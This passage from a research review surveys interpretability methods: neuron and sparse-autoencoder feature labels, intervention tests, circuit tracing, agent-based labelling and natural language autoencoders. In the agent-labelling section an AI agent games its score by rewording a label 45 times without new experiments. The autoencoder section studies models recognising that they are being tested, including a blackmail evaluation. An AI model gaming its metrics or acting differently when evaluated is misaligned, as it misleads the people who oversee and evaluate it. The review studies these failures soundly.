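For each task, the researchers made 256 pairs of prompts and ranked the neurons in three ways: by how confidently the labels linked them to the concept, by how closely their activity followed the concept in the test prompts, and at random. They then copied the activations of the top 1% of neurons from one prompt to the other, then the top 6%, and so on up to 100%. An intervention succeeded if the model gave the answer for the prompt the activations came from.

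On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Labels about numbers did better than chance, but neurons chosen by their activity did far better. Copying all the neurons had an effect on every task, although in the middle and later layers the researchers had to copy several layers at once. The neurons therefore carried information that the model used, but the labels were a poor guide to which ones did. Huang and colleagues conclude that someone who used the labels to decide which neurons to edit might as well choose at random.

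The activity ranking had an advantage because it used the test prompts themselves, but the random ranking had no advantage. The result is also less informative for rare concepts, because most neurons in the top 1% must have other labels. For example, if 0.1% of labels mention plurals, about six of the 6,400 neurons in an average GPT-2 XL layer have such a label, but the top 1% contains 64 neurons. This limitation doesn't apply to verbs or locations, which have hundreds of labelled neurons per layer.

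### Whether single neurons were a fair unit

Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron changed the model's answer as the neuron's label implied. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best followed the concept accounted for 80% of the effect, but this group still contains more than a thousand neurons. The researchers suggest that individual neurons are the wrong unit for studying what a model uses.

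The test was fair to the labels, since each described one neuron, but it counted only whether the answer changed completely. A neuron that supplies a small part of a signal would fail even if its label were right. Shilov and colleagues' six neurons for words after "an" had a large effect together and almost none individually.

Groups of SAE features can have large effects too. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports an experiment on tasks that a model has to work out from its prompt. Ablating nine selected features reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features matched for frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. The smallest drop in any of the experiments was 4.3 percentage points, which was still larger than the drop for the matched features. These results are evidence that the model uses the selected features,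 but they don't test the features' labels.

### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report a case in which labels passed an intervention test in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

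To look for the intermediate step, the researchers built a substitute for part of the model, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The substitute imitates the model's neurons with 30 million features, each active on few inputs. It keeps the original's attention patterns and adds uninterpretable correction terms wherever the imitation is inexact. The researchers traced which features influenced which others on this prompt, read examples of text that activated these features, and sorted the features by hand into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin".

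They settled the labels before testing these groups in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but had little effect on the "say a capital" group, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most specific test, they ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and found a group of features for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

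The experiment is good evidence that the original model represents the state and uses it to choose a capital on this prompt, because damage to an arbitrary part of the model would be very unlikely to have produced the capital of California. Some of the other results are weaker evidence because the method guarantees them. It holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer respond as the traced connections predict. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

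The swap doesn't show that the features are the model's own units. They came from the substitute, and a different way of dividing up the same activity might also have produced "Sacramento". It also doesn't show that the model always takes two steps, since the researchers found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two steps. The researchers suppressed features by setting them to negative values, which the features never take in normal use. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because the replacement's features fitted less well into the computation.

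The label "Texas" is also approximate. One feature in the group responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this prompt but might matter for another. If a label this broad is accurate, the swap should also change the answers to other questions, such as which states border the one containing Dallas, but an experiment on capitals doesn't test this. The researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

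### Opening a path that the model does not normally use

An interchange intervention can produce exactly the predicted answer even if the model doesn't normally use the component. Makelov and colleagues show how with their three-neuron network. Suppose that the input is 1 and a researcher copies activations from a run in which the input is 5:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output (2h₂ + h₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
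| Input 1, unchanged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, unchanged | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 with h₃ from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 with h₁ from input 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1 with h₂ from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1 with the direction h₁ + h₂ from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Copying h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect. In the last row, the researcher copies the direction that weights them equally. This sets the sum h₁ + h₂ to 5, as in the second run, and leaves the difference h₁ − h₂ at 1, as in the first. Therefore h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

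The value of h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while h₂ affects the output but is dormant, meaning that it never varies on real inputs. The intervention uses the variation in h₁ to activate h₂, which makes the direction seem to carry information from the input to the output.

Language models have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, a layer's 3,072 neurons pass on their results as only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on what follows. Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in a task where the model reads "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and should answer "Mary". Earlier research found that layers 7 and 8 send later layers a signal about the position of the repeated name, and that the neurons in layer 8 contribute little to it.

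The researchers searched for directions whose patching has a desired effect, then copied the activations along these directions between sentences with the two names in opposite orders. They measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction of 100% means the model has no preference on average. For comparison, they also removed the disconnected part of each direction, which is the part that the weights applied next to those activations turn into zero.

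| Copied activations | Preference reduced by | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All layer 8 neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the layer 8 neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying one direction in layer 8 cut the preference almost in half, but copying all the neurons in the layer, including everything along that direction, slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a part of it that is disconnected from the output. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, and the researchers think the model does use it to do the task.

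Interventions can also miss a real effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a small network with known features, where the direction matched to one feature pointed opposite to that feature. Steering along it pushed the output below zero, and the network sets negative outputs to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the layer 8 direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom helped develop the search method, respond in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that such directions are facts about how networks represent information. A network's activations vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may also have a disconnected part.

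They apply the test for disconnected parts to h₃, which both sides agree does carry the input. Raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the h₃ direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying the value along this new direction from input 5 to input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject h₃.

This calculation leaves the new direction shorter than the original. Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the new direction to that length gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. But the misleading direction h₁ + h₂ then passes too, because the two directions become the same when their disconnected parts are removed. The three-neuron network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between its directions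 artificial, because the same network can be described in rotated coordinates where the misleading direction takes the place of h₃.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They consider an intervention that switches only 4.2% of answers a failure, and they report success rates of around 85% in a study of another model. Makelov and colleagues had argued that counting switched answers is too strict a measure, because several parts of a model often contribute to one signal. For example, three parts that each reduced the preference by half would together reliably change the answer.

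Both sides expect such directions to be common and disagree mainly about what finding one means. Whether the experiment supports a label for the layer 8 direction depends on what the label means. The experiment supports the claim that changing the direction can influence which name the model prefers, but not the claim that the model normally uses the direction to track the names' positions. If the model did, copying the whole layer should have weakened the preference. The layer could contain two signals that normally cancel out, which would explain why the preference didn't weaken, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely.

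### Features that do the most damage when removed

Researchers often select features for study by how much worse the model predicts text without them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that removing a feature can do a lot of damage whatever its label. Many language models produce a few enormous activation values at certain tokens, so a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer. An SAE can rebuild this direction from dozens of features that each point partly along it and partly elsewhere, as long as the other parts cancel out. Removing one of these features leaves some of those other parts uncancelled, which makes the model's predictions much worse.

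Different SAEs reconstruct the direction from different features. On average, 47 of the 50 most damaging features in a GPT-2 SAE had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random initialization, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

The paper also compares label scores for the 100 most damaging features with those for 100 random ones. Two language models, Qwen and Mistral, tested each other's labels. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance.

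| Model | Most damaging (Qwen wrote labels) | Random (Qwen wrote labels) | Most damaging (Mistral wrote labels) | Random (Mistral wrote labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.714 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 | 0.789 | 0.586 | 0.764 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 | 0.773 | 0.669 | 0.734 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.800 | 0.832 | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.783 |

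In the first three models, the features that seemed to matter most had worse labels than random features, although the size of the gap depended on which model wrote the labels. In the other two, the damaging features had labels that were about as good as those of random features, or better. When the researchers removed the dominant direction before training the SAE, the scores of GPT-2's most damaging features rose to 0.727 and 0.715.

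They also tested whether the damaging features had a specific use. From the top 50, they selected the five that worked best for switching a model between "is" and "are", then copied those features' activations from a sentence whose subject differed in number. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, this never switched the verb. After they excluded features that pointed even slightly along the dominant direction, it switched the verb in 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, it switched the verb about 65% of the time with or without this exclusion. Heavy damage from an ablation is therefore weak evidence for a label unless the damage is specific to the labelled concept.

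### Reading a feature's role from the weights

The model's weights show part of a feature's effect, without example text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiply a feature's direction by the weights that turn the model's final activations into scores for each possible next token. The result shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. For one feature of Gemma-2-9B, the top tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

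Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models meet this standard. The exact share means little because it depends on cut-offs that the researchers set at the median of one layer.

An ablation test supports the method. The researchers removed semantic features from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. Removing a semantic feature changed the score more than removing a matched non-semantic feature in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The test used only the prompt that activated each feature most, so the result may not apply to weaker activations.

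The same approach can find features that affect what the model attends to. Liu and Deng multiply a feature's direction by the next layer's attention weights to see whether the feature changes which earlier tokens the model attends to, or how much attention the feature's own token receives. Removing the features they identified typically changed attention at least nine times as much as removing matched features. A label based on example texts could correctly describe when such a feature is active without mentioning its effect on attention.

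A label can even suggest the opposite of what a feature does. In the late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that is typically active just before the word "Austin". Someone who saw only its top-activating examples might label it "about to say Austin", but its output weights make "Austin" less likely.

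## Labels built from outputs, circuits and counterexamples

An explainer given only the text before the word "Austin" can't determine that a feature makes "Austin" less likely. To label such a feature correctly, it needs other evidence, such as the feature's effect on the model's output or its response to inputs that could disprove a first guess.

### What a component makes the model say

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly in sentences about business and competition. Strengthening it makes the model write about war. Neither "business competition" nor "war" is a good label alone, because the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

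Gur-Arieh and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write labels from three kinds of evidence:

- **Top examples** are the passages that activate the component most, as in the usual method.
- **Projected tokens** are the 50 tokens that the component's direction most favours and the 50 it most suppresses, according to the model's output weights. Finding them takes a single matrix multiplication, but leaves out any effect that passes through later layers.
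- **Changed tokens** are the 20 tokens whose scores rise most and the 20 whose scores fall most when researchers hold the component at a high activation. The model reads 32 short random texts while they do this.

The researchers then tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the component and five that should not. The label passes if the first five activate the component more on average. In the output test, the researchers strengthen the component while the model containing it continues openings such as "I think", and do the same with two random components. A judge model reads the label and the three sets of text, then picks the set that matches the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

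| Evidence given to the explainer | Input test, neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Output test, SAE features of Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 85.6% | 49.2% |
| Projected tokens | 71.2% | 56.5% |
| Changed tokens | 74% | 54.9% |

Across about 12,000 components in four language models, labels written from inputs described inputs better, and labels written from outputs described outputs better. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually improved both descriptions. For Gemma-2, combined labels beat the best single source by 6 to 10 percentage points on each test. The main exception was on the input test, where the best labels were those that Choi and colleagues had picked from many candidates by simulation score.

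The output scores overstate how many labels are informative, because the judge can succeed by guessing. If it recognised every informative label and guessed on the rest, a success rate of 56.5% would mean that about 35% of the labels were informative about the output, compared with 24% of labels written from top examples. The input test is also lenient. The label "business competition" would probably pass when applied to the feature that promotes "trade war", although many sentences about business may not activate that feature.

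Output-based labels can also describe SAE features that seem dead. Researchers have never found an input that activates these features, so there are no top-activating examples to label them from. Gur-Arieh and colleagues labelled such features in Gemma-2 from their outputs and used the labels to find inputs that activated some of them.

### Looking for inputs that break the label

Labels are often too broad, and testing them on random passages that don't activate the feature seldom reveals this. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select sentences that closely resemble activating ones but don't activate the feature, then check whether the label wrongly predicts that they will. Their explainer refines a label over several rounds and writes it as a set of separate components, so a feature that responds to two unrelated things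 doesn't need one vague phrase to cover both.

Ma and colleagues report that the new format and the repeated refinement both improved the labels, and that the similar sentences exposed biases in existing methods. But an explainer that may add a component for each counterexample can make almost any label fit, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "hard to vary" standard should prevent. Only new counterexamples can test a revised label, because the explainer has already fitted it to the sentences that prompted the revision.

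### Agents that design their own tests

A language model can also run this search itself, choosing each experiment based on the results of the last. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent an SAE feature, and the agent proposes several labels, designs experiments to test them and revises them based on the results. Labelling in a single pass often fails to describe neurons that respond to more than one concept. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several agents together to describe these neurons.

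In a project for the SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an agent's labelling with ordinary labelling and with the work of human experts. They first read the labels that EleutherAI's software had written for 50 features of Gemma-2-2B, and judged 19 (38%) inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described inputs when the feature was about the next word. Three were hard to read, including one that used 89 words for a pattern the researchers could describe in 14. The other two were false, including "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".

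Their agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could look up examples at different activation strengths, steer the model and score its own labels. Its most useful tool tested a proposed label in four ways:

- It wrote sentences that should activate the feature.
- It wrote sentences that should not.
- It wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the supposed concept.
- It wrote unusual cases meant to prove the label wrong.

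One feature seemed to respond to "video". The agent tested it with sentences about music videos and found that it responds to recorded evidence, not to videos in general.

The experts had similar tools and wrote labels that covered edge cases and effects on the output. The table gives average scores for 27 features.

| Who or what wrote the labels | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's software | 85.1% | 78.8% |
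| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% |

On these measures, the experiments brought no improvement, and the most careful labels scored worst, possibly because the scorer applied complicated labels badly. For one feature, the software's label, "The phrase 'so far'", had a detection score of 97.5%, while an expert's label, which mentioned "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. The expert's label includes the phrase in the software's label, so it should predict activity on nearly all the same passages. The scorer is therefore a more likely cause of the gap than an error by the expert. Haiku 4.5 also did the scoring, and a stronger model might have applied the labels better.

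Parkhamchuk and Payne see weak evidence that the features themselves impose another limit. Each feature's best score from any of the three sources averaged 91.6% for the five features whose activity was most concentrated on a single token, and 76.7% for the five whose activity was most spread out. A feature that responds to many loosely related things may have no short label that fits. But longer labels for such features are harder for a scorer to apply, so these results can't separate the two explanations.

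Because the agent could see its scores, it also began optimizing for them. In one run, it reworded a label 45 times to gain 2 percentage points, without running any more experiments. It rarely used its steering tool, since a correct statement about the output doesn't raise a detection score. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and EleutherAI's software. Agents can run better tests than a single pass allows, but they have little incentive to report the results if the final score rewards only short descriptions of inputs.

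### The case for returning to neurons

Most of this work labels SAE features, because researchers have widely regarded single neurons as too polysemantic to label. Turner, Wu and Batson still took that view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), where they describe each neuron as contributing to several features of a computation, in ways that depend on the context.

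Two months later, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata helped to write *Zoom In*, which described the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, and started the OpenAI project that labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The essay, which Cammarata presents as a working hypothesis, attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new meanings during training by branching out from ones it already has. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated meanings.

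Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of them are when the network has newer architectural improvements and the same size and training data. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated concepts to share them, because the improvements added no neurons. Versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

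For language models, the main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, and it concerns the "poles" of a neuron. In many current language models, a neuron's activation is a product of two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

Here g and u are different weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is strongly negative, so g acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as u, which can be positive or negative. Each sign is a pole, and the two poles may need separate labels. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

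OpenAI's project had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but the two figures come from different models and standards. The new figure depends on what the auditor counts as one job and how weak an activation the auditor considers. Cammarata acknowledges this, citing a "Titanic" neuron whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. In other cases, the neuron seemed to have an unrelated job but was detecting that "boat" came next, which the labelling tool had missed because it looked only at earlier words.

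People can find some link between almost any two concepts, so connecting a neuron's meanings after the fact could easily produce just-so stories. Watching the neuron during training is a better test. If Cammarata is right, new meanings should appear one at a time, each close to an existing one, and the essay reports that this has happened in every case Cammarata has checked. It would also help to know how often auditors call two meanings related when they come from different neurons.

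Other researchers have reached compatible conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues on theoretical grounds that a model at full capacity probably uses superposition in its residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its results) but not in its neurons. Using it in both places would add too much noise to the computation, and the residual stream needs compression more.

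### Grouping a neuron's activity by circuit

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis in more detail in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, at Goodfire, where Cammarata also works. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

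That result affects how strictly labels should be judged, because the audit by Huang and colleagues counted even the weakest activations. If a model barely depends on weak activations, a label that describes only the strong ones may be good enough for explaining what the model does, but not for someone who treats any activation as a sign of the concept. Weak activations could also matter more on rare kinds of text without changing the average loss much.

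To find out what a neuron's strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues trace the subcircuit that connects it to the earlier neurons that drive it and the later neurons that use its output. They then cluster similar subcircuits into modes, each representing one computational role. Two passages with little in common can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same role in both. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For instance, one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

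The number of modes depends partly on the clustering method. Random directions in BERT looked as coherent as its neurons, so the modes' support for neurons in particular depends on how they compare with the random-direction baselines that Tigges and colleagues also ran.

An agent then experimented on each neuron and wrote a description. One of the four tests of these descriptions, mode classification, concerns the differences between a neuron's modes. The other three resemble tests that researchers have used on SAE features:

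- **Detection:** a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** ablating a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. Activity simulated from the description undid 73% of the damage that the researchers considered restorable. This test covered only the neuron's strong activations.
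- **Input synthesis:** a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most informative of these three methods because it weights errors by how much they affect the model. A description that predicts activity on the wrong words will restore little of the model's original behavior, even if it gets the topic right. Detection against random text rarely reveals that a description is too broad, and input synthesis rarely reveals that one is too narrow.

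### Two texts about John

Modes combine a neuron's inputs and outputs, but sometimes the output alone explains why unrelated texts activate the same neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John". Its automatic label, from the set by Choi and colleagues, describes when the neuron activates and doesn't mention John.

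Shone, who did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Dunlap, a researcher at Anthropic, point out that a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector **w** to the residual stream:

contribution = activation × **w**

A neuron can therefore respond to many different texts, but it can push the model in only one direction or its opposite. The "John" neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so its useful contribution is in the direction of −**w**. A label based on its largest positive activations, or on **w** without the minus sign, would miss its main function.

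The vector itself could still promote unrelated concepts together, but Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is consistent with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, since a neuron that promotes "John" can respond to both password tools and the Gospels. The label "promotes 'John'" can be accurate even where a label for those inputs would look incoherent. But someone who sees the neuron active can't tell from that label whether the text is about computer security or the Bible.

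They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. In another experiment, they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, which fits the failure of earlier attempts to change an answer through a single labelled neuron. The neurons they changed generally represented concepts related to the fact.

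In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tried using such neurons to detect harmful text and steer models. A Claude agent or a similarity search chose the neurons based on their top examples, automatic labels and outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, labels based only on inputs had been little better than chance for choosing which neurons to change. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the output evidence alone, but they suggest that choosing neurons by both their inputs and their outputs can be useful.

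### Which texts, and how many neurons

All these results depend on the texts that researchers run through the model, as did the labels for BERT's neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), makes this objection to Goodfire's work. People want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in new situations, so labels that work on familiar text may fail where they matter most. The post suggests trying prompts with patterns that the model has to learn on the spot, nonsense, strings known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It also proposes a useful minimum standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Another reason to want outside tests is that Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial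 interest in finding that models are legible.

One outside group has begun by examining the claim that few neurons matter at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. For the model that Goodfire studied, the published figure of 7.8% covers only the neurons in the experts chosen for each token. It leaves out a shared expert that is always on and that Goodfire didn't alter. When the shared expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or needs 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

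The group also found that dividing tokens among experts can make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons activated most strongly on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the model sent to that expert. Sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens before examining the neurons. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. It is preparing a labelling study of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

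Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though these made up a smaller share of the total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Nobody could explain a prediction by reading 286,000 labels, even if all of them were accurate.

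## Descriptions written by models trained to read activations

Some researchers train a language model to describe all of a layer's activations at once, rather than describing individual components. The model takes the full list of the layer's activations at one token, called an activation vector, and writes a few short passages of English about that point in the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced Anthropic's version, the natural language autoencoder (NLA).

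### How a natural language autoencoder works

An SAE rebuilds a layer's activations from a few items in a dictionary. An NLA rebuilds them from a written description, using two models that both start as copies of the model under study:

- The **verbalizer** receives the activation vector **h** in place of one token in its prompt, and writes a description of it.
- The **reconstructor** has only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description, without the original text or **h**, and outputs an estimate **ĥ**.

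Training has two stages. In the first, the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off at a random point and describes what a language model would be attending to there. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation vector at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions, and training adjusts both models to reduce the reconstruction loss:

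loss = average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²

This loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the reconstructions improved. To keep the output in English, the researchers also penalise the verbalizer when its word choice drifts too far from what it was after the warm start.

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

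FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²)

where **h̄** is the average activation vector. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average had an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor had an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The warm start typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

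### Checks that do not rely on the reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested several descriptions by other means. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally ends with "rabbit". Before the model had written any of the second line, the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit repeatedly. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. With strong enough steering, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and mostly chose "mouse" or "house". This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

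Steering with a vector made from the word "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, although the edit added no mention of odd numbers. The original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

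The descriptions also helped to explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt reached the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language of the eventual reply and rarely named another foreign language. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the replies untranslated, and they later found such training data. Finding this data is good evidence for the descriptions, because the NLA's training could not have produced it.

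### Whether the model recognized a test

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognize that someone is evaluating them, and their written reasoning may not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this recognition in NLA descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found such signs in any of the 50 descriptions.

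Nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognized a test, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect it:

- **Real use or evaluation.** They flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts, and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested.
- **Steering.** They steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a similar prompt that didn't. Steering towards the test raised the measure in all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it.
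- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The percentages themselves mean little. A transcript is flagged if the description of even one of 50 tokens shows awareness of being tested, so a false alarm rate of one in a thousand per token would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The measure also misses cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it flagged fewer transcripts than the model openly mentioned a test in. Even descriptions of tokens right beside such a mention did not show awareness.

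### Made-up details

Descriptions written by natural language autoencoders (NLAs) often contain false statements about the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post from the MATS research programme, 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details.

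Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and call it confabulation. They advise reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, checking claims against the original text where possible, and confirming important findings by another method. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method less cautiously, as turning Claude's thoughts into text.

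### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a low reconstruction loss shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation vector, not that the description is true. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry", and adds that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The list of words may be enough for the reconstruction. If so, deleting the claim about the model's purpose, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not make the reconstruction worse.

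A small invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose that a model reads texts on only four subjects and has one activation vector for each. The verbalizer and the reconstructor have settled on this code:

| Subject of the text | Description | Vector rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Football | "cooking" | Football |
| Cooking | "tax" | Cooking |
| Tax | "weather" | Tax |
| Weather | "football" | Weather |

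The FVE is 1 even though every description is false. Anyone who compares a description with the text will notice immediately. A paraphrase test may not reveal the code, because a reconstructor that is itself a language model would probably treat "preparing food" like "cooking". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased real descriptions or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. That is evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but the FVE could also stay high with a code like this one.

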